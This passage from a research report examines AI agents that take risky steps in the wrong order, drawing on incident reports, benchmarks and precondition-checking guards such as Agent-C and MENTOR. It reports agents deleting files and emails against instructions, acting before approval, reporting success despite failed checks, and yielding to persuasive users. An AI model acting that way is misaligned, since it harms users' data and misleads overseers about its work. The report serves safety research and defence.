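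Testing a repair before releasing it is normally the right order, but in this rebuild the test itself does the damage, so a rule that puts tests first would have made things worse. The experiment shows that a shared database can cause such a loss. Wang and colleagues couldn't see Replit's logs, so they couldn't establish whether Lemkin lost his data this way.

### The 48,000 files: a cleanup that followed links

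In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells the story from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so the numbers come from one person's account.

Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to replace an old test copy with a fresh one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to recover the rest.

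Building the new copy before deleting the old one wouldn't have helped, because the deletion would have followed the junctions to the wrong files at any point in the plan. A safe plan would have first removed the junctions without following them, which takes a different command from the one the agent ran. A copy of the project on another machine would have limited the loss, as many Reddit users told the developer, but that step was missing too.

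This developer had given sound, standard instructions to work on copies, test them, and keep the originals, but the copies weren't separate from the originals.

### Right order, lost files

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lost a user's files even though its steps were in the right order. The user, a product manager, had asked it to move the contents of one folder to a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files. On his reconstruction, Windows then treated the missing folder's name as a new name for each file in turn, so each file overwrote the one before. No other order would have worked, because the folder has to exist before files can be moved into it. The agent should have stopped when the first step failed or checked that the folder existed. This is a real case of the mistake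 the shop's agent makes when it carries on after a failed restore.

In another case, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, lost files even though it copied them before deleting the originals. It was reorganising documents that Apple's iCloud service had moved off the user's computer, leaving empty placeholders behind. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident and tested two commercial coding agents on it, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each lost the files in all three of its sessions, and neither detected the danger. An empty placeholder could pass the user's own check because it could carry the right checksum, a short code meant to confirm that two files are identical. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't repeat the mistake.

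A test can be inadequate in the same way. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, first tried the agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it only to suggest deletions. Wang and colleagues write that the agent shortened its record of the conversation, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. Yue had tested before deploying, but the test inbox was too small to show how the agent would handle a large one.

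In each of these cases, a program that looked only at the names of the steps would have found nothing out of place.

### Three collections without a code for order

Three research groups have collected incidents on a larger scale. They worked in different ways, and none of them recorded order as a cause.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub against 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues concerned safety, leaving 789, and three people confirmed 547 of those as genuine failures. They rated 326 as high or critical: 150 had caused immediate, irreversible harm, and 176 were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. Users lost data in 170 cases. The researchers also assigned contributing factors from a set of seven. The most common was the agent's failure to give the user's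 constraints priority, and none of the seven concerns the order of actions.

One of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases shows how a wrong order might go unnoticed in such data. Over an eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and wrote 555 lines of replacement code that didn't work. The order was wrong if the agent planned to test the replacement after the deletion, but if it never planned a test, a step was missing. They classify the case under destructive operations, which is correct either way. Yet one of their proposed remedies is an ordering rule that would require agents to read the current state of a project before making high-impact changes to it.

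Wang and colleagues used language models to search the web for reports and compare each with the most detailed source available. From 253 reports they kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent led to harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Many are demonstrations by security researchers. Only 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72, with 32 cases.

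They then rebuilt 96 incidents, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause, so theirs is the only one of the three collections whose causes were tested experimentally. But they assign each incident a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, and so they classified the ordering error at DataTalks.Club as a wrong target.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked them all but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement. The registry has fields for how an event began, how independently the agent acted, what protections were in place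 and whether anyone suffered real harm, but none for the order of steps. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

These are the codes under which a wrong order would most likely end up:

| Collection | Nearest code | Records | Why a wrong order could be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Destructive operations | 134 of 547 | The agent deletes before it has a working replacement or backup |
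| Al Hasan and Biswas | Constraint and instruction violation | 221 of 547 | The user told the agent to do one step before another |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong target | 25 of 199 | An earlier step changed what a later command acts on |
| Wang and colleagues | Unchecked authority | 27 of 199 | The agent acts before a confirmation that people would require |
| Kumar and colleagues | Safety failure without an adversary | 92 of 487 | The code covers every accident that no attacker triggered |

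Most records under these codes probably have nothing to do with order, and incidents caused by a wrong order may also be recorded under other codes. The share of incidents caused by a wrong order is therefore unknown, and these numbers give neither an upper nor a lower limit for it.

Relabeling the collected incidents would help only in part. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Without those, readers can't tell whether a check came too late or never happened. For example, press reports blamed an outage at Amazon Web Services on a coding agent that had decided to delete an environment and recreate it, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The press reports don't show whether building the new environment before deleting the old one could have avoided the outage, or whether that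 was impossible because the two couldn't exist side by side.

### Which incidents become public

Even perfect labelling would give only the share of published incidents that fit the definition, and published incidents are an unrepresentative sample. People write about losses that are large, visible and a little strange. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent severe failures and miss much of what companies resolve internally. Their cases also come largely from a few popular tools, especially Claude Code. Kumar and colleagues add that the numbers depend on who publishes. The largest block of their records comes from a single independent research site, and people rarely report safeguards that worked.

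None of the collections counts how many tasks agents completed without incident, so none can provide a failure rate. In Wang and colleagues' data, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This may be because agents became more error-prone, more people used them for more things, or journalists took more interest. The collections also overlap (the Replit deletion is in at least two), so adding their totals would count some events twice.

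Wrong orders can also go unreported because they cause no harm. When an agent runs a check too late but the check happens to find no fault, the owner has nothing to post about. Incident collections therefore contain only the runs that went badly, and finding the harmless ones requires observing agents at work whether or not anything goes wrong.

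## How often agents break ordering rules in tests, and why

Researchers who test agents record every run, including those where a step came too late but did no harm. How often agents break ordering rules depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents that control simulated household robots often take a risky step before they have made it safe. But on short coding tasks, four recent models always ran the test their instructions required before handing in their work.

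### Why the final result is not enough

Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be dirty. If the robot puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards, a test that inspects only the final state misses the mistake, just as it would miss a late check in the shop's migration. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *IS-Bench* to argue for process tests, which check whether a condition holds at the right moment during the run.

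Every safety condition in their benchmark belongs to a risky action and applies either before or after it. "The plate is clean" is a before-condition for placing the apple, so a program inspects the simulated kitchen just before the robot places it. "The stove is off" is an after-condition for turning the stove on, and the agent meets it if a later action turns the stove off. *SafeRelBench* expresses a before-condition as a formula:

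if *aₖ* = *R*(*g*), then *g* holds in *sₖ₋₁*

Here *aₖ* is the agent's *k*th action, *sₖ₋₁* is the state just before it, *g* is the condition, and *R*(*g*) is the risky action that *g* applies to. In the shop's migration, *g* could be "the live result has passed its check", and *R*(*g*) could be deleting the old table.

For agents that work with software, a process test can instead use the trace to see which tool call came first, but a loosely worded check can miss violations. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates checks from written manuals. In one of its examples, an agent has to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch an item, but the printed formula requires only that *some* inventory check come before *some* assignment. An agent that assigned a worker, checked the inventory and then assigned a worker again would satisfy it. A "weak until" formula,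 like the one for the shop's deletion, would catch this agent because it forbids any assignment before the first inventory check.

Once a test records safety as well as completion, researchers have to decide how to count unfinished runs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses five outcomes. A completed run is either safe or unsafe. An incomplete run either crosses a hazard boundary, makes safe progress (or stops for a safety reason), or achieves nothing useful. The paper avoids using the share of completed runs that were safe as a main measure, because an agent can raise that share by being incapable or by blocking everything. Lu and colleagues report an extreme case of a similar problem in one setting, where the 2025 model Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the before-conditions it triggered but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

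Completion scores alone are just as misleading. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Of the 4,461 unsafe runs, 4,344 (97%) still completed the task. The paper's totals imply that about 86% of the safe runs did, so ranking the runs by completion would have slightly favoured the unsafe ones. A run counted as unsafe if the agent crossed any boundary the researchers had set in advance, so these figures don't measure how often agents got the order wrong.

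### Household robots

Lu and colleagues built 161 household scenarios with 388 risks in a physics simulator. About a quarter of the risks require a safety step before the risky action, and the rest require one after it. The agent sees pictures of the room and chooses one action at a time. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested in 2025, completed 81.3% of the tasks but completed only 33.8% of all tasks safely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, at 42.5%.

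GPT-4o met 81.5% of the after-conditions it triggered but only 16.7% of the before-conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% and 30.3%. After-conditions are easier because the agent has the rest of the run to meet them, and its own list of past actions shows, for example, that the stove is on. To meet a before-condition, the agent often has to notice something in a picture, such as a stain, in time. When Lu and colleagues added a written description of the starting scene, agents improved more on before-conditions than on after-conditions, which fits this explanation.

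These failures can't all count as ordering errors, because a robot that wipes the plate too late gets the same score as one that never wipes it.

*SafeRelBench* comes closer to testing order, and it uses 2026 models. In 72 of its tasks, one object rests on another, and moving the lower object first can make the upper one fall or tip over. *SafeRelBench* attributes the failures in these tasks mainly to handling the objects in the wrong order. Matched control tasks use the same format and simulator without that hazard.

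| Model | Completed, with one object on another | Completed safely | Completed, control tasks | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 40% | 97% | 93% |

All three models can do the ordinary tasks, and they almost always complete the control versions safely. When one object is on another, more than a third of the tasks they complete include an unsafe step. The agents get only a general instruction to think about safety here, so they have to work out the ordering rule themselves.

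### Written procedures

Office work is different because someone has usually written the rules down. In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 663 customer requests to a bank, a library, a vehicle licensing office, a health care provider and an online market. (They later renamed the benchmark SOPBench, which is separate from other researchers' SOP-Bench.) The agent's prompt contains the rules. For example, before renewing vehicle insurance, the agent must verify that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle currently has insurance.

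A second copy of the system enforces the same rules in program code and provides the correct outcome for comparison. To pass, the agent must take no forbidden action, leave the database in the correct state, and complete every required check before the action that depends on it. An agent that skips a check therefore fails even if it guesses correctly that the customer qualifies.

Violations of this last requirement were the most frequent error. In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before acting, passed 92% of the health care tasks, where GPT-4o passed 74%. These models are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The scores also don't separate verifications that came too late from those that never happened.

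Anand and colleagues give a rough breakdown of failures on their benchmark, which has 285 tasks in six domains, based on manuals of up to 16,644 words. GPT-5.4 wrote the checks and, separately, a formal model of the manual's rules. A logic solver then searched for traces that only one of them would accept, so that the researchers could have the differences repaired. The researchers ran six models five times on each task and classified all 10,895 failed checks.

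In 76% of the failures, a call was missing, either one the task required or one that a before-or-after rule referred to. So at most 24% were cases where both calls were present but in the wrong order, and that 24% also includes other failures, such as calls the manual forbids. Missing steps therefore outnumber misplaced ones by at least three to one in this benchmark, though the true ratio could be somewhat different because a call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing.

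The weaker models often changed data before they had read any. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, never did this in the airline and retail tasks, where it also performed best. Anand and colleagues think its developers may have trained it to read first. If so, other models can be trained to do the same, but a comparison of six models can't establish that reading first caused the better results.

### Coding agents

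*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on 16 programming tasks in Java. Each agent does every task twice, once with a language model playing a neutral user and once with it playing a rude one, which gives 32 runs per agent. GPT-5.4 reviews each complete run. The researchers work for Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent, and most of the results are for that agent running on different models.

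With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at least 15 of the 32 reviews found that the agent had skipped or merged steps, edited or tested before it had approval, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. One run jumped from step 2 to step 8. In another, the agent began editing when it was only supposed to explore the project. Some of these faults, such as reporting two steps in one message, are harmless, but editing before approval is a case of late permission.

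The number 15 is approximate. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the same runs for behavioural pitfalls instead of instruction-following, it found skipped checkpoints or premature actions in 11 of 32. Podivilov and colleagues have compared GPT-5.4's judgments with human judgments only informally. Gemini was also not typical of the strongest models, scoring 52 out of 100 for following instructions, against 75 for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same software.

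*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler tasks. The agent runs one named test, or adds an entry to a list and then runs a test, and submits its work. In one version, the instruction states exactly which check to run and how often. Four recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) each attempted 48 such tasks eight times, and none ever submitted before running the required check. None submitted early either when given 190 unfinished runs by a much smaller model, each stopped when a required check was still outstanding.

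The four models tested too much more often than too little. When the instruction left the amount of testing open, they did more testing than the task needed in 64% to 98% of runs, often by running a project's entire test suite. This makes it hard to argue that language models simply tend to skip checks.

The two studies tested agents under different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. In the runs with a stated check, the agent typically ran two or three commands and had one rule to remember. The Gemini runs averaged about 41 tool calls under long, detailed instructions. More rules and longer runs may explain the difference in results, but so may the models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

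### Not knowing the order, and knowing it but not following it

If the shop's agent deletes the old table before checking the new one, it may not know that the check should come first, or it may know and delete the table anyway. Explaining the rule helps only in the first case. The trace looks the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by changing the conditions and running the task again.

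Before the run, Lu and colleagues asked agents to describe the hazards they would need to consider. GPT-4o identified 53% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66%. An agent that can't name a hazard beforehand probably won't plan around it, although it may notice it later, for example when it opens a cupboard.

Another approach is to state the rules in the prompt. When the prompt listed every safety condition, GPT-4o met 91% of the conditions it triggered, up from 62%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92%, up from 74%. Lu and colleagues conclude that these agents mostly failed to recognise the risks and could follow the rules once they had them. Some models followed the stated rules less well than others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from meeting 19% of before-conditions to 90%, but InternVL3-78B went from 18% to only 51%.

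In an intermediate version of the test, the prompt told the agent to identify the risks itself before planning, instead of listing the conditions for it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then met 53% of before-conditions. The prompt added no new facts about the kitchen, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of these hazards. An agent that misses a hazard may therefore lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it unless prompted. The instruction also lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 81% to 54%, while the share of tasks it completed safely stayed at 34%.

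*SafeRelBench* tested similar prompts on 2026 models, in the tasks where one object rests on another. One prompt gave safety tips for the specific scene, and a stronger one also told the agent to turn each tip into an action or a caution. The prompts helped some models but not others, and sometimes the agent acted more safely but completed less. So missing information is probably not the whole problem for newer models either.

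The clearest evidence that agents break rules they know comes from tests that keep the rules fixed and add pressure. In health care tasks, Li and colleagues had a simulated user repeatedly try to persuade the agent to do what the user wanted. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 51% to 26%. The rules were in the prompt both times, so missing rules can't explain the drop. But the persistent user also made the conversation longer, and a fairer control would have been a user who talked just as much without pushing.

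The shop could test its own agent in the same way, on a copy of the database. It would ask the agent for the correct order, let it run the migration, then repeat the run with the ordering rules in the prompt, and again with an owner who is in a hurry. An agent that states the correct order and then breaks it has a different problem from one that can't state it. To tell which problem its agent has, the shop would need to compare the answer and the action in the same case. Lu and colleagues' overall percentages don't show whether an agent avoided the same hazards it named.

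### How well the proposed causes fit the evidence

One proposed cause is that the rule exists only as text in the prompt, so nothing stops the agent from breaking it. This was true in all of these benchmarks, and agents broke many rules in them. But a written rule can be enough when it is short and the model is strong, as the runs without any early submission show. Li and colleagues' persuasion test shows how easily such a rule can fail. Measuring how much the lack of enforcement contributes requires comparing results with and without enforcement, as some of the work on precondition checks does.

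A second explanation is that the agent loses track of the rule during a long task. A real example is the OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation. In benchmark tests, Li and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o did worse as the number of rules for an action increased, and also when the prompt described tools that the task didn't need. These results are only indirect evidence, because they concern how much the agent has to read rather than how long ago it read the rule.

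Anand and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this explanation. All six models had more trouble with three customer service domains than with airline cabin safety, which had the longest manual. The customer service manuals were much shorter, but the tools in those domains were harder to use correctly. A direct test would put unrelated work between the rule and the risky step, then check whether the agent breaks the rule more often than in a short version of the same task. It would also have to show that the extra work didn't just make the task harder in general, which requires a difference between two differences. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* calculates a statistic of this form for safe completion.

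Sometimes the fault lies in a tool. When Gemini CLI lost a user's files, the agent had mistaken a failed command for a successful one. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works, along with practitioner reports, and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. For example, Kimi K2.6 came last in Podivilov and colleagues' ranking mainly because an outside service mishandled the arguments of its tool calls.

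Tool failures don't explain everything. In 13 of the 32 reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the agent overstated its checks or reported checks that nobody could confirm. In at least one run, it reported success even though the trace contained two failed checks, which it either overlooked or left out.

Parallel calls could also produce a wrong order, since many agents can issue several tool calls at once. If the shop's agent requests the live check and the deletion together, the software may run both at the same time, and the deletion may finish first. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it happens. Podivilov and colleagues found a fault in how Explyt's agent handled parallel calls, but the fault crashed a run, and they don't report any steps in the wrong order. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview issued only 1.24 calls at a time on average, so parallel calls are unlikely to explain most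 of its skipped steps.

The last candidate is training that rewards completion more than procedure. Luo and colleagues give a precise version of this argument. Developers often train coding agents with a reward that depends only on whether the finished work is correct. Suppose the agent has already made a correct edit but hasn't yet run the required test. Whether it submits now or runs the test first, its chance of success is the same number, *c*. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the model chooses action *a*. The training signal at this point is the sum, over all possible actions, of the change in π(*a*) multiplied by the expected reward:

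Σ ∇π(*a*) · *c* = *c* · ∇Σ π(*a*) = *c* · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. The reward therefore doesn't teach the agent to run the test.

By the same calculation, it doesn't teach the agent to skip the test either, but a preference for less work can push the agent to do so. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of actions in which the better one always avoided unnecessary checking. Afterwards, the model submitted without the required check in up to 11.9% of its runs on one set of tasks. When they added pairs in which running the required check was better than submitting early, these premature submissions disappeared. Training can therefore cause agents to skip checks, at least in a small model. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to any commercial model, and the large models tend to test too much, which suggests that the pressure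 on them may go the other way.

A comparison by Podivilov and colleagues shows that a less careful agent can get a higher completion score. DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than DeepSeek V4 Flash at stopping between steps and waiting when required. Both passed 87.5% of the formal checks, but Flash scored higher for its final results, 73 to 66. Podivilov and colleagues describe this as trading compliance for progress. But Flash was also more than twice as fast, and the runs had a time limit, so it might have finished more work even if it had stopped and waited as reliably as Pro.

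Words like "trading" suggest that the agent made a choice, but a trace can't show whether it did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reported success after failed checks, it may have lost track of the failures in pages of output or been hiding them, and the trace would look the same either way. The agent's own explanation would again be weak evidence, but repeated runs can make one reading more likely. If an agent stops skipping the check once the rule appears right next to the risky step, it had probably lost track of the rule. Forgetting is a poor explanation if the agent skips the check mainly when the check would fail.

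## Checking preconditions before each step

Some agents break an ordering rule that is already in their prompt, so repeating the rule may not help. Before a tool call runs, a precondition check tests whether the conditions for it hold. Suppose the shop's agent proposes `delete_table("orders_old")` straight after migrating the live database. The precondition check searches the trace for a successful live check, finds none and blocks the deletion, so the agent has to do something else next.

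### Where the check can sit

The easiest place to put a precondition check is the agent's own prompt, which can tell the agent to check the conditions itself. This is a weak check, because the same model proposes the call and judges it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, measured the effect of having a second model do the judging. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and turned each company's written policy into a flow chart. In one version, GPT-5.4 had the chart in its prompt. In another, a second copy of GPT-5.4 tracked the agent's position in the chart and told it the next required step before each reply. The table shows how often all four runs of a task succeeded, averaged over 40 tasks in each domain.

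| Setup | Phone company | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Agent with the flow chart in its prompt | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Second model with the policy as plain text | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| Second model with the flow chart | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Putting the chart in the prompt helped a little in one domain and hurt in the other. A second model without the chart didn't do much better. The large gain came only when a second model followed the chart and software stored its place in the chart between turns. That version could also intercept a forbidden call, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from enforcement rather than reminders.

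A second model can also act purely as a judge. DynaGuard, the guard system that let an agent disclose Sofia Li's order, checks the agent's calls against a policy written in plain English. Nobody has to translate the policy into code, and the judge can interpret free text, but it sometimes allows calls it should block and blocks calls it should allow. When Kamath and colleagues ran it with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 38% to 77%, but the share that both followed the rules and completed the task fell from 26% to 10%.

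Training a model to judge each tool call before it runs helps. The judge trained in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) caught between 89% and 97% of the unsafe calls in three sets of traces. Those calls came from malicious users and from instructions that attackers had hidden in the agent's data, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge would catch calls made in the wrong order.

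A precondition check written as fixed code always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put small functions called gates in front of an airline's tools. Each gate receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". One of the four gates requires the agent to read a record before changing it. With all four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a smaller test that nobody has repeated.

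Engineers can write such rules in a special-purpose language instead of ordinary code. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe one in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop's rule would look like this:

```
rule @keep_old_table
trigger delete_table
check !live_check_succeeded
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". An engineer still has to program `live_check_succeeded`, which here would be a function that searches the trace. Enforcing an ordering rule requires that access to the trace. Progent, another guard system, checks only the current call's arguments. Earlier steps can affect its decisions only through a language model, which may rewrite the rules after each allowed call. In one test domain, agents could install software only after a successful security scan, so the guard needed to start allowing the installation partway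 through the task. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that across all of Progent's runs in that domain, a call went from forbidden to allowed only once.

The check can also be built into the tool. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tool that cancels an order rejects the call if the order is no longer pending. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from adding gates there, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. If the shop controls the code of `delete_table`, the simplest safeguard is to make the function reject calls until the live check has succeeded.

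Finally, code can select the cases that need judgment and leave the decision to a person. "Ask the user" is one of the responses available in AgentSpec. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes through, but if he isn't a verified family member, the agent has to wait for confirmation.

### Approving a plan in advance

If the agent asks for that approval only once, at the start, the approval doesn't cover steps it adds later. Suppose the shop's owner reads the seven steps and tells the agent to go ahead. The live migration then stops halfway because the disk is full, so the agent revises its plan. It will now delete the old table to free space and then migrate again.

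The approved plan included the deletion, with the same tool and the same argument, so a safeguard that compares each call with a list of approved calls would let it through. But the owner approved a deletion that came after a successful live check, and the revised plan puts it before the check.

The shop could treat any departure from the approved sequence as a new plan that needs a new approval. This is safe, but long tasks rarely go as planned, and an owner who has to approve many versions of a migration may not read each one closely. The shop could instead ask her about the deletion just before that step and show her the results so far. She could also give a conditional approval at the start, such as "you may delete the old table once the live check has succeeded". Software can enforce this ordering rule however often the agent revises the other steps.

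Approving a command in advance is even riskier when its effect depends on something outside the plan. At DataTalks.Club, unpacking the old archive changed what `terraform destroy` would delete, so anyone who had approved the command before then would have approved a different deletion from the one that later ran.

The check also needs a trustworthy record of the approval. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace so that rules can require it. If the agent makes that call itself, the trace shows only that the agent reported an approval. Kang and colleagues' verifier instead looks for consent in the user's own messages and accepts facts about the account only from tool results. For a deletion, the shop could require approval through a button that the agent cannot press.

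### Agent-C: checking each call with a solver

Kamath and colleagues' enforcement software, Agent-C, takes written ordering rules and guarantees that every call it allows follows them.

The engineer first writes a "before" rule. In slightly simplified notation:

```
Before(delete_table(name = n), True,
       check_result(db = d), output == "sound")
```

The first part names the call that the rule restricts. The second, `True`, means the rule applies to that call whatever its arguments. The third names the call that must have come earlier, and the last is a condition on that earlier call, here that its result was "sound".

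Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃):

∀*t* [ call(*t*) = delete_table → ∃*t′* < *t* ( call(*t′*) = check_result ∧ output(*t′*) = "sound" ) ]

In words, for every position *t* in the trace where the agent deletes a table, there is an earlier position *t′* where it ran the live check and the result was "sound". This expresses the same kind of requirement as the weak-until formula, but it can also refer to arguments and results.

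Suppose the agent has completed steps 1 to 4 and now proposes the deletion. Agent-C records the trace as facts (position 1 is `back_up`, position 2 is `restore_backup`, and so on) and adds the proposed call at position 5. It passes the facts and the rule to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 searches for a complete run that starts with these five calls and obeys the rule. None exists because the rule requires a live check with the result "sound" at one of the first four positions, and other calls already occupy them. Agent-C therefore rejects the deletion. If the agent runs the live check at position 5 and the result is "sound", a deletion at position 6 passes.

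The solver needs to find only one acceptable continuation. Requiring every continuation to be acceptable would block almost everything, since nearly any run could still go wrong later. Agent-C also has "after" rules, such as requiring an agent to close every file it opens. A run with an open file can still satisfy this rule, so the agent may continue. If the agent tries to end the run before closing the file, Agent-C marks the ending as an error.

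A rejected call never runs, and the model has to generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the tokens (the small pieces of text the model generates) back to the function name and have the model generate again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities needed for this, so for Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C resends the whole prompt. On the small model Qwen3-8B, discarding tokens used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt and lets the agent continue.

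Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
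| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 34 new tasks in which a user tries to get something the policy forbids. On the 17 retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the rules only 24% of the time and did what the malicious user wanted 29% of the time. With Agent-C, those rates were 100% and 0%. Averaged over all the ordinary and hostile tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

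The 100% score is expected from the design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rules, it still will after any call that Agent-C allows is added. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The score measures compliance only with the written rules, so it doesn't show that those rules cover the company's whole policy or that the policy prevents all harm. Both models failed the airline tasks more than half the time despite following every rule.

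The gains in completed tasks are small, between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of the gain may come from agents no longer skipping checks on tasks they could already do. The guard didn't make the agents less useful on these tasks, which is a common worry about guards, but it did make them slower. Qwen3-32B took about 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without.

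### MENTOR: marking dead ends and suggesting the next step

MENTOR, released in October 2026 by the MANTRA benchmark team, starts from a manual written for people. Its running example is a company's travel policy. An employee's agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

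Three copies of a language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments, translate the manual into temporal logic. The first writes the rules, and the second writes example traces and labels each one as allowed or forbidden by the manual. An ordinary program applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement. The first copy then corrects its rules or disputes the label, and the third settles any dispute the other two can't resolve. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

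The distance rule becomes a weak-until formula that forbids booking from *x* to *y* until the agent has checked the distance from *x* to *y*. MENTOR keeps a separate copy of the rule for each route, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. If the employee asked for a trip, the manual also requires the agent to book one successfully before ending the task.

MENTOR turns these rules into a turn-based game on a finite graph. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment determines the result, such as a distance of 700 km or a failed booking. Each node in the graph represents the requirements that the rest of the run still has to meet. Before any task begins, a program searches the graph and marks the calls after which the run can no longer end in compliance with the rules.

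Checking whether a step still leaves a compliant way to finish can reveal ordering rules that nobody wrote down. Suppose the shop's manual has only two rules: the agent may not finish until a live check has succeeded, and it may not run the check after the old table is deleted, because the check compares both tables. Neither rule explicitly puts the check before the deletion, and deleting the table first breaks neither rule at that moment. But the agent then can't run the check, so it can never finish. MENTOR would mark the deletion as unsafe until the check has succeeded. Agent-C's solver also looks for a compliant ending, so it could reject the same deletion.

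MENTOR also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing and suggests them to the agent. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the relevant sentence from the manual and a specific call to make first, such as `check_result("shop")` for the premature deletion. If the order is right but an argument is wrong, a solver looks for a permitted value. An agent that tries to book business class without an urgent reason receives the same call with "economy" filled in.

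Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and report Pass^5, the chance that all five runs succeed. On four MANTRA domains, two of them adapted from τ²-bench, the results for two commercial models were:

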